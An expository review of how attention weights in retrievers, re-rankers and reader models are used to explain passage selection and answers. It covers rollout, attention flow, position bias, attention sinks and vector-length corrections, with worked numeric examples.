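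In the readers that Cui and colleagues tested, by contrast, attention from the question to the passage hardly mattered, probably because those readers compute span scores from the passage tokens. A re-ranker computes its score from [CLS], and the question tokens are a convenient place to collect evidence from the passage before it reaches [CLS]. DPR's reader computes both kinds of score, so this attention may well matter for its choice of passage even if it hardly matters for its choice of span.

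Vast and colleagues also blocked all attention from [CLS] to other tokens, starting at the first layer and extending the block to later layers. Performance did not fall until the block reached the last few layers. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025) cites a similar earlier result, that [CLS] in MonoBERT starts to collect relevance signals only after layer 16. An early-layer map of what [CLS] attends to would therefore reveal little about why a passage scored well.

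To find individual matching heads, Vast and colleagues took the largest weight that each question token gives to any passage token and averaged these over the question:

M = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j a(i, j)

They compared M for relevant and randomly chosen passages, head by head. In MiniLM, M differed most in head 9 of layer 4 and head 9 of layer 7. Lu and colleagues, who intervened on outputs in the same model, also rated both among the three most important matching heads. When observed weights and an intervention agree in this way, that is about the best evidence available that a head does what its attention pattern suggests.

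The agreement is about matching, but a match is not always relevant. The differences shrank when the comparison passages were ones that a search engine had retrieved but human judges had rejected. In MonoBERT-large, the two heads that had stood out most no longer did. Vast and colleagues infer that these heads respond to shared vocabulary even when a passage is irrelevant. They also found that MonoBERT's most important components changed considerably from one unfamiliar dataset to the next, whereas MiniLM's stayed much the same. A list of matching heads from one model and dataset may therefore not apply to another.

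### A leak through the softmax

The masking method can also affect the result. Cui and colleagues changed the scores before the softmax, so the remaining weights in a row still summed to 1, whereas Vast and colleagues set weights to zero after the softmax. When Vast and colleagues let [CLS] attend only to itself in every layer, MiniLM still kept about 80% of its ranking performance. That should be impossible if no information about the passage reaches [CLS], and they acknowledge that their set-up leaks information.

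Information about a passage can reach [CLS] through the softmax denominator. Suppose the exponentiated score of [CLS] for itself is 4, while those for all other tokens add up to 4 with one passage and 12 with another. The weight of [CLS] on itself is then 0.5 with the first passage and 0.25 with the second. Setting the other weights to zero doesn't remove this difference, so the remaining weight still carries information about the passage.

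Vast and colleagues then masked all other attention and set this weight by hand. MiniLM's predicted relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. They suggest that MiniLM's score is high when it detects no signs of irrelevance, but this experiment used only one question and one unrelated passage.

### Training a retriever on a reader's attention

If a reader's attention reflects which passages are useful, it could replace the human labels normally used to train a retriever. Izacard and Grave (2020) tested this in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, using a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder. Its encoder pairs the question with each passage and encodes each pair separately. Its decoder then attends to all the encoded passages as it writes the answer. The decoder's cross-attention matrix has one row per answer token and one column per passage token.

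For each passage p they compute

G(q, p) = mean over j, k, h of α(0, j, k, h)

where α(0, j, k, h) is the score between the first output token and input token j of that passage, in layer k and head h. These are scores before the softmax, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense. The choice matters. If one token in a passage of 100 has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.1, although a softmax over that passage would give the one token more than 99% of the weight. G therefore measures how strongly the decoder matches the passage as a whole.

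"Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering" reports a first test in which the reader answered 48.2% of questions exactly right when given 100 passages from DPR. It answered 42.9% with only DPR's top ten passages, and 46.8% with the ten that had the highest attention scores. The comparison favors attention somewhat, because the reader had to process all 100 passages to compute these scores. For the same reason, this method can't be used to search all of Wikipedia.

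Izacard and Grave therefore trained a dual encoder to reproduce the scores. They turn both the reader's scores and the retriever's scores S into probabilities over the passages with a softmax, written G̃ and S̃, and minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = Σ_p G̃(q, p) · (log G̃(q, p) − log S̃(q, p))

The loss is zero when the two distributions match. If the reader's scores give two passages 0.7 and 0.3 while the retriever gives them 0.5 each, the loss is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08. The new retriever then fetches new passages, a new reader trains on them, and the cycle can repeat.

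When training started from BM25's passages, the share of Natural Questions validation questions with the answer in the top 20 passages rose from 59.3% to 80.4% in two rounds. When training started from a BERT model with no retrieval training, the share rose from 4.8% to 67.8% in three rounds. With DPR's passages as the start and a large reader, the whole system answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for the same type of reader with an ordinary retriever.

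Taking the maximum score over a passage's tokens instead of the mean lowered the top-20 figure after one round from 76.4% to 72.5%. Taking the maximum over heads barely changed it, at 76.1%. Averaging over heads hides which head found a passage, but this matters little if the only purpose is to rank passages.

The trained retriever learned from links between answer and passage tokens, but it is still a dual encoder, so its own attention matrices are no easier to interpret than DPR's.

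### Using attention as the score itself

A generative language model can rank passages by attention without any training. In-context re-ranking puts the candidate passages before the question in the prompt, so the causal mask lets the question tokens attend to every passage. The method adds up the question tokens' attention weights on each passage over all heads and layers, then sorts the passages by their totals.

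Some of this weight has nothing to do with the question, because a passage can attract attention through its position or length. Running the model again with an empty question such as "N/A" estimates that part, which can then be subtracted. In an invented example, passage A receives 0.12 with the real question and 0.10 with the empty one, while passage B receives 0.08 and 0.02. A scores higher with the real question, but B ranks first after the subtraction, with 0.06 against A's 0.02. The QRHead method counts attention from only certain heads.

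In-context re-ranking only works for passages that fit in the prompt. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval as Attention*, had earlier used attention to search a whole collection, with a model they call ReAtt. It is a single T5, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. The first B layers of the encoder process question and passage separately, as a dual encoder would. In layer B + 1 the question tokens attend to the passage tokens for the first time, and the scores in that layer rank the passages. For head h,

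r_h(q, d) = avg_i max_j (Q_i · K_j)

Q_i is the query vector of question token i, and K_j is the key vector of passage token j. If two question tokens have scores of (4, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3) with three passage tokens, the maxima are 4 and 3, and the passage's score is their average, 3.5. Vast and colleagues later used the same statistic to look for matching heads, except that the retriever uses scores from before the softmax. Since the key vectors do not depend on the question, the system can compute and index them in advance.

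Jiang and colleagues tested T5-large, with B = 12, before any training for retrieval, using 100 BM25 passages per question from Natural Questions. Only four of the 24 heads had scores with a non-trivial correlation with human relevance labels (0.137, 0.097, 0.082 and 0.059). When they searched Wikipedia with the best head, the top ten passages contained the answer for 43.5% of questions, compared with 55.5% for BM25. They suspect that attention trained on a few hundred tokens at a time is poorly suited to comparing millions of passages.

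Jiang and colleagues trained the retriever to match the decoder's attention to each passage, as Izacard and Grave did, but made the retriever and reader parts of the same network and trained them together. The retriever's final score for a passage is a weighted sum over attention heads, and in practice the learned weights always settled almost entirely on one head. They report that the system matched or slightly exceeded strong retrievers and readers that were trained separately.

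ReAtt partly restores the link between question tokens and passage tokens that a dual encoder lacks. Its retrieval score is an average of one number per question token, and each number comes from one identifiable passage token. A list of these pairs is therefore a faithful explanation of the score by construction. The meaning of the pairs is less clear, because after 12 layers each token's vector already contains information from other tokens.

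### Retrieval inside a frozen model

In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) argue that models with attention already have a retrieval mechanism that only needs to be elicited. Their system, INTRA, uses T5Gemma2, a recent encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes every passage once, and INTRA uses the stored vectors both to select passages and to generate the answer.

To search, INTRA adds 64 trained vectors, called retrieval tokens, to the question and runs the decoder with ten BM25 passages as initial context. It then combines the decoder's cross-attention queries from all layers into one set of query vectors and scores every passage in the collection:

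s_i = Σ_a max_b (q_a · k_b) / √d

Here q_a is one of the combined query vectors and k_b is one of the stored vectors of passage i. Normally each decoder layer would need its own keys, made by multiplying the stored vectors by a matrix W. INTRA avoids this by multiplying the query by Wᵀ instead, which gives the same result because q · (kW) = (qWᵀ) · k.

Hoffer and colleagues tested INTRA on a pool of 759,000 passages. On HotpotQA, its top five passages included all the required evidence for 70.1% of questions, compared with 54.8% for the best other retriever. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop set, the figures were 50.2% and 35.4%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, INTRA scored 30.7% and the best alternative 31.9%.

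"Elicit" is a generous description of the procedure, because although the model stays frozen, INTRA trains the retrieval tokens' roughly 164,000 parameters on labelled evidence from the training sets of the same four benchmarks. The mechanism seems to need a good deal of help, since the HotpotQA figure drops to 38.7% with one retrieval token instead of 64, and to 40.7% without the initial BM25 passages. INTRA is also coarser than ReAtt for tracing. By default it averages each passage of about 130 tokens into seven vectors before scoring, so a high score can't be traced to a single word.

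### From ranking passages to explaining answers

A method that ranks passages well across thousands of questions must be using information about relevance, but the top-ranked passage for any one question may not be the source of the answer. A reader could give a relevant passage a high score and still produce the answer from what it learned in training, or take it from another passage with the same fact. Izacard and Grave's ten-passage test shows that attention selects useful groups of passages, but it doesn't show which of the ten a given answer depends on.

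Hoffer and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the model 20 retrieved passages for each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions, removing the passages one at a time, and measuring how much the log-likelihood of the correct answer fell. The log-likelihood in the table is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, so a fall of 1.43 means the probability drops to about a quarter of its original value.

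| Rank of the removed passage | Fall in exact match (points) | Fall in log-likelihood | Labelled as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.43 | 72% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 4–5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 6–10 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 11–20 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 1% |

On average, the answer depends most on the passages with the highest scores, which is stronger evidence of a connection between the scores and the answers than a good ranking alone. But the connection is weak for individual passages. The correlation between a passage's score and the change in exact match was only 0.072, the same as for a baseline that compares passages with the encoded question and does not use the decoder's attention. INTRA's scores were better than the baseline's at identifying the passages whose removal clearly hurt the answer.

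Much of the pattern in the table also comes from separating evidence from distractors. Among passages labelled as evidence, the loss from removing one grew as the rank got worse, from 2.06 at rank 1 to 3.54 at ranks 11 to 20. A larger loss means that the answer depended more on the passage, so these results suggest that the decoder relies more on lower-ranked evidence, although Hoffer and colleagues interpret them as showing that it relies less.

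Hoffer and colleagues' most informative test uses questions with two pieces of evidence: a passage that contains the answer and a "bridge" passage that connects it to the question. Removing the answer passage lowered the log-likelihood by 6.05, while removing the bridge lowered it by only 0.16. The answer passage therefore mattered far more to the model, although a person would need both to justify the answer. Yet when INTRA retrieved both passages, the one with the higher score was the more important one in just 47.3% of cases. Hoffer and colleagues call this no better than chance, though the confidence interval of 46.0% to 48.6% is entirely below 50%.

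The training objective may account for this, because it rewards equally high scores for all labelled evidence and so doesn't favour the passage with the answer over the bridge passage. INTRA also computes its scores in a separate run, before the decoder receives the final passages or generates any of the answer. The scores therefore show what the retrieval step selected, and tracing the answer would require the attention from the run that generated it.

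## Tracing attention across layers

Suppose a reader answers "Sauron" because "villain" took in information from "bad guy" in layer 3, and "Sauron" took in information from "villain" in layer 8. No single attention matrix contains the whole path from "bad guy" to "Sauron". The weight of "Sauron" on "guy" could be close to 0 in every layer, even though "bad guy" in the question influenced the answer through "villain".

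Because each layer mixes the vectors further, finding out which input words contributed to an answer means combining the matrices of all the layers.

### How much of a word stays in its position

The mixing would matter little if each vector still came mostly from its own word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues checked this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using BERT-base and 408 short texts with 21,723 tokens. They trained a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then looked for the input token in the same text that was closest to the result. In the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time.

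That is a fairly easy test, since each text has only about 50 tokens to choose from. Brunner and colleagues also measured how much each input token contributes to a vector:

c(i, j) = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

Here x_i is the input vector of token i, e_j is the vector at position j in a later layer, and the derivative measures how much e_j changes when x_i changes slightly. Dividing by the sum over all tokens gives each token's share of the total.

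| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The two results are compatible because a vector of 768 numbers can retain enough information to identify its word while responding mostly to other words. So "villain" is still a reasonable name for its position in layer 8, but the word itself typically accounts for only about an eighth of what the vector responds to.

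Most of the rest comes from nearby words. On average, the closest neighbours contributed most in every layer, although distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. A weight on "villain" is therefore often a weight on the phrase around it. Brunner and colleagues note that [CLS] is an exception to this pattern, which is awkward for DPR because its retriever and passage selection both depend on that token.

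### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along a link:

1. Average the matrices of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A per layer.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I to account for the residual connection. I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
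3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with the top layer on the left and the bottom layer on the right.

The second step comes from a simplified version of the layer. If attention adds AV to the vectors V, the result is V + AV = (I + A)V. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so halving the matrix makes each row sum to 1 again. This simplification leaves out the feed-forward network and the matrices that turn token vectors into value vectors, and it assumes that the old vector and the attention output contribute equally.

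Suppose a text has only two tokens, "villain" and "guy", and the network has two layers. Each pair below gives a token's attention weights on "villain" and "guy", in that order.

| Layer and token | Raw weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "villain" | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, "guy" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Layer 2, "villain" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.05) |
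| Layer 2, "guy" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |

In layer 2, "villain" has a raw weight of only 0.1 on "guy". But its own position, which it attends to heavily, already contains a good deal of "guy" from layer 1. Two paths lead from the final vector of "villain" down to the input "guy":

- through "villain" in the middle: 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38
- through "guy" in the middle: 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375

The rollout score is their sum, 0.4175. Matrix multiplication does this for every pair of tokens at once.

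For the same attention matrices, the result depends heavily on the weight given to the residual connection. Leaving the connection out gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Keeping 80% of the old vector in each layer and taking 20% from attention gives about 0.17.

### Attention flow

The other method, attention flow, treats the links as pipes and each weight as a pipe's capacity. The score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could run from a final vector to an input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The amount entering each position in between must equal the amount leaving it.

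The narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example, the path through "villain" can carry 0.4 and the path through "guy" can carry 0.05, so the total flow is 0.45. In a deeper network, several paths may share a pipe's capacity, so adding up the path limits would count some capacity twice. A maximum-flow algorithm avoids this.

A flow score is never lower than the rollout score for the same pair, because the rollout proportions are one permissible flow through the network. Flow scores also don't have to sum to 1. The final vector of "villain" has a flow of 0.65 to its own input and 0.45 to "guy", which totals 1.10. Flow scores measure how much information could have passed from each token. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, they were spread more evenly over the most attended tokens than rollout scores were.

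Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as O(d·n²) and that of flow as O(d²·n⁴). With 12 layers and 128 tokens, d·n² is about 200,000 and d²·n⁴ is about 39 billion. Doubling the input length multiplies the rollout figure by 4 and the flow figure by 16.

### Different weights with the same output

Both methods use attention weights directly as measures of how much each token contributes. But Brunner and colleagues proved that for long inputs, many different sets of weights give the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce an output of 1. The rest of the network receives the same output in both cases, but rollout would give the middle token three times as much credit in the first case.

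In BERT-base, a value vector has 64 numbers. With 128 tokens, a row of attention weights can change in at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this subtraction removed the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers.

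Abnar and Zuidema suggest using effective attention in their own methods. Those methods would need some adjustment, because effective weights can be negative, and a negative number makes no sense as a proportion or as the capacity of a pipe.

The proof covers only how weights and values combine, not how queries and keys produce the weights, so it leaves open which alternative weights a head could actually produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) examines that earlier step and finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the key vectors. In any case, the proof means that a large weight is not enough to conclude that a different weight would have changed the answer, though it doesn't invalidate the row of weights the head actually computed.

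### Comparing the scores with word removal

To test their methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". In 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the tokens by this change and by the [CLS] token's attention to them, and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

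| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But for this task, raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents only its own word, does almost as well as they do, at 0.69.

The advantage also shrinks when the comparison is with input gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to each word. The last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.53.

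The scores correlated only weakly with gradients on a second model, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that was trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Over 100 examples, the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

Neither task is question answering. Verb agreement usually depends on one noun in a short sentence, but a question answering system has to match a question to a passage and then select a phrase, so good results on verb agreement may not carry over.

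### A comparison on SQuAD

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, did compare rollout with other methods on question answering. They ruled out attention flow as too expensive for large language models. Their own method, AtMan, changes the attention and observes what happens to the answer:

1. Run the model and record its loss on the answer, which is low when the model considers the answer likely.
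2. Choose one input token and multiply every other token's attention score for it by 0.1, before the softmax, in all heads and layers.
3. Run the model again. The increase in the loss is the importance of that token.
4. Repeat for every input token.

For the text "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the next word, the method gave the token "burgers" the highest importance. It needs one run per token but no gradients, so it uses little more memory than the model normally does. It can also suppress a whole chunk of text at once, which saves time on long documents.

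Multiplying scores by 0.1 lowers a score of 4 to 0.4 but raises a score of −4 to −0.4, so a token that the head was ignoring can gain weight. Deiseroth and colleagues tried adding a negative constant to the scores instead, which avoids this. In image tests, however, that version worked less well with an extension that also suppresses similar tokens. The extension is useful because information may occur more than once, and suppressing only one copy leaves the other available. Retrieved passages that repeat the same fact would pose the same problem.

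Deiseroth and colleagues gave GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters, passages from SQuAD, each followed by a question. They measured precision as the share of total importance that each method assigned to the words of the labelled answer in the passage. AtMan averaged 73.7%, a method that combines attention with gradients 72.7%, integrated gradients 49.5%, and rollout 23.1%.

Rollout performs clearly worse, though still above chance. The average answer has 3.4 tokens and the average passage has 152.7, so spreading the importance evenly would give a precision of about 2%.

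The comparison also somewhat disadvantages rollout. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for encoders, so Deiseroth and colleagues had to adapt it by adding the answer to the end of the prompt and reading the rows of the answer tokens. A generative model predicts each token from the position before it, so each of these rows belongs to the prediction of the next token, not of the answer token at that position. Rollout also takes no account of the model's output, and neither do the attention weights it is built from.

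The precision measure is also limited because a method scores higher for highlighting the answer. In the Sauron example, a method that highlighted "villain" would score lower, even if that word led the model to output "Sauron". The test therefore measures agreement with human labels, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### The pull towards early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema warned that the causal mask in generative models would bias both rollout and attention flow towards the beginning of the text. They recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

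The bias appears even if a model's attention favors no token. Suppose there are three tokens and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The table shows how rollout distributes the last token's score over the three inputs.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Three layers, attention only | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
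| Three layers, 0.5A + 0.5I | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so any share of the score that reaches it stays there, while later tokens lose some of their share in every layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without residual connections, the whole score converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The proof assumes that the learned query, key and value matrices stay bounded. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it.

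Real models do not collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why with a version of rollout that uses a different residual weight in each layer:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

They estimate λ for each layer from a normal run of the model. A smaller λ keeps more of each token's own vector and so favours recent tokens. Position encodings that raise the attention scores of nearby tokens have the same effect. Combined with the causal mask's bias toward early tokens, this often produces a U-shape in which the beginning and end of the text count for more than the middle. The last row of the table above already has this shape.

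Herasimchyk and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare these profiles with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. This distance reflects how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn one profile into the other. It averaged 0.62 for attention-only rollout and 0.09 for their version, a reduction of about 85%. The reduction was about the same compared with the usual 0.5A + 0.5I, so in these models, giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half was hardly better than ignoring it.

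Their averages over many texts show how much influence a position usually has, but not that the corrected rollout picks out the right words in a particular prompt. For some of the models, they also included the value vectors in the calculation, so the residual weight is not the only change from standard rollout.

When a reader model has 20 retrieved passages in its prompt, a high rollout score for the first passage may therefore have little to do with its content. But removing the whole position effect would also be a mistake, since measured influence varies with position in a similar way and the model may really draw more on the first passage because it comes first.

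### When all rows become the same

An attention map is supposed to show what one particular token draws on. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, examine how much of this difference between tokens survives the multiplication. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which compares every pair of rows i and k in the rollout matrix R:

κ(R) = ½ · max over i, k of Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

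κ is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the example with "villain" and "guy", κ is 0.35 for layer 1 and 0.70 for layer 2, but only 0.245 for the product of their matrices. Biccari and colleagues show that when κ is small, every row is close to the average row. The rollout matrix then gives one general ranking of the inputs and hardly any information about which token received information from which input.

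They tested this on transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and health measurements, with one token per measurement. The right-hand column, added here for comparison, shows what the value would be if κ halved exactly in every layer.

| Layers | Measured κ | Exact halving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

When all tokens in a layer have the same attention row, 0.5A + 0.5I exactly halves the differences between tokens. The measured values are close to exact halving, so the fixed residual weight probably determines much of the rate at which the differences shrink. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, which also suggests that the differences vanish more because of the calculation than because the network loses information.

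These were not text models, and Biccari and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply elsewhere. But if a 12-layer reader behaved similarly, the rollout row for "Sauron" would nearly match the row for a comma, so it would not explain why the reader selected "Sauron".

Biccari and colleagues describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads. They explicitly say it is not a causal explanation or a faithful attribution, because it omits the value and output projections, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks. When they compared it with a gradient-based estimate of each measurement's importance, the two methods shared between half and three quarters of their top six measurements on average, but their rankings of all 72 were almost unrelated.

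## Why a large weight can carry little information

Rollout treats each attention weight as an amount of information, but a weight is only a multiplier. Through one head, token i receives this vector from token j:

α(i, j) · f(x_j), where f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight, and x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. W_V and b_V turn x_j into the value vector, and W_O converts the value vector to the width the rest of the network uses. If the resulting vector f(x_j) is very short, token j adds almost nothing even when its weight is large.

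Suppose that "Sauron" attends to only two tokens in some head.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| villain | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

An attention map would show four times as much attention on [SEP] as on "villain", although "villain" contributes five times as much.

### Vector lengths in BERT

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the length of f(x) in all 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the length typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

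BERT gives large attention weights to [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas, but these tokens generally add little when measured by the length of their contribution. For these tokens, larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors. The pattern is strongest for [SEP], where the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

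This supports the suggestion in *What Does BERT Look At?* that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to collect. The paper had found that changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions. Attending to [SEP] can work as a "no-op" because its short vectors add little to a head's output, even when their weights are large. The short vectors also fit the masking tests of Cui and colleagues, in which a reader model performed almost as well when it could not attend to one of its special tokens.

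Among ordinary words, rarer ones tend to have longer vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, which an attention map doesn't show. Still, the 22% variation in vector length will rarely reverse a fourfold difference in weight between two ordinary words. Correcting for vector length matters most for special tokens and punctuation.

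In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which received heavy attention but had a short vector.

### When long contributions cancel

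Length ignores direction. Suppose a token's new vector is the sum of three contributions:

- a = (4, 0), with a length of 4.00
- b = (−4, 1), with a length of 4.12
- c = (1, 2), with a length of 2.24

The sum is (1, 3). Vector c makes up only 22% of the three vectors' combined length, but the two longer vectors largely cancel, so the sum points in nearly the same direction as c.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) gives two reasons why the length of a contribution vector can mislead in practice. First, the vectors point in widely different directions, especially in the early layers, so direction matters as well as length. Second, a few entries in a vector are disproportionately large, and they dominate its Euclidean length because every entry is squared.

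Their method, ALTI, scores a contribution by how close it lies to the output vector y. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between entries, written ‖·‖₁:

score of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − contribution of j‖₁)

Dividing each token's score by the sum of the scores over all tokens gives that token's share. In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 4 and the distances of a, b and c from y are 6, 7 and 1. The scores are 0, 0 and 3, so c's share is 100%.

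That result is also debatable. Removing a alone would change the output from (1, 3) to (−3, 3), so a matters even though b offsets it. How to divide credit between contributions that cancel depends on the question being asked.

Even a contribution close to the output vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an illustration in which a head with an attention weight of 0.30 adds about 0 to the answer's score, while one with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3.

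### Attention sinks in language models

Generative models concentrate attention on the first tokens of the prompt even if those tokens are irrelevant to its meaning, much as BERT does with [SEP]. *Surgery* (2026) describes these attention sinks as ubiquitous in both small and large language models.

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head that has no useful information to add can't reduce its output by lowering all its weights. Suppose that every f(x) has a length of 2.0 and points the same way. Any distribution of weights then adds a vector of length 2.0. If one token's f(x) has a length of 0.1 instead, the head can put 95% of its weight on that token and add a vector of length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.195.

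The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. If every prompt opens with the same token, that token has the same vector in a given layer, whatever the passages contain. Its contribution can still vary in size because its weight depends on how well the other tokens match, so information about them can leak through the softmax denominator. The same kind of leak let MiniLM rank passages with most of its attention masked.

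How much weight lands on the first token depends on its score and on the length of the prompt. If its score exceeds those of n other tokens by g, and the others are all equal, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n)

With g = 10, the first token receives 96% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 85% in one of 4,000 and 52% in one of 20,000, so a share measured on short prompts may not hold for a prompt full of retrieved passages.

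Recent papers explain attention sinks in different ways. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues from trigger-conditional tasks, in which the correct behaviour depends on whether a trigger is present. A head that should act only on a trigger still has to put its weight somewhere when the trigger is absent, so a sink can serve as a no-op. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sinks in that model to a single circuit, a set of components that work together.

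*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) compares sinks with diagonal patterns, in which tokens attend to themselves. Both patterns limit how much a token takes in from others. This can prevent oversmoothing, in which token vectors become too similar.

If sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to 1, one remedy is to give the head another way to contribute almost nothing. Gated attention, the subject of *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. When this factor is near 0, the output is too, whatever the attention weights are, so the head no longer needs a sink. The claim that sinks are necessary concerns softmax attention and does not rule out this remedy.

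### A heat map of retrieved passages

In a prompt of 2,001 tokens, the first token might receive 0.80 of a row's weight. The other 2,000 then share 0.20, or 0.0001 each on average. A passage token with ten times that average has a weight of 0.001, which is 1/800 of the first token's. If the colour scale runs from 0 to the largest weight, the attention map shows one bright column and almost nothing else.

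The usual remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights. In this row, that multiplies each of them by 5, so the order and ratios of the passage weights stay the same.

Rescaling hides how much total attention the passages received. If an analyst rescales each head before averaging, this can reverse the passages' ranking. In the following invented example, head A gives the passages very little attention and head B gives them much more.

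| | Sink | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, raw | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Head B, raw | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| Average, raw | 0.59 | 0.169 | 0.241 |
| Head A, rescaled | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Head B, rescaled | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average, rescaled | – | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Passage 2 gets more attention than passage 1 in the raw average, but less if each head is rescaled before averaging, because a head that put 2% of its weight on the passages then counts as much as one that put 80% there. Zhang and colleagues averaged within each layer before rescaling, which keeps the original order.

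Rescaling also leaves any other sinks in place. If full stops or the separators between passages have short vectors, as punctuation does in BERT, a passage with many of them can still look more important than it is. Multiplying each weight by the length of f(x) reduces the values for all such tokens, including the first token, which then doesn't need to be removed.

### Adding the rest of the layer

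The contributions so far come from the attention heads alone. A fuller account also has to include the residual connections, the feed-forward network and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation, which BERT applies after each of the two residual connections in a layer, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each entry by a learned factor.

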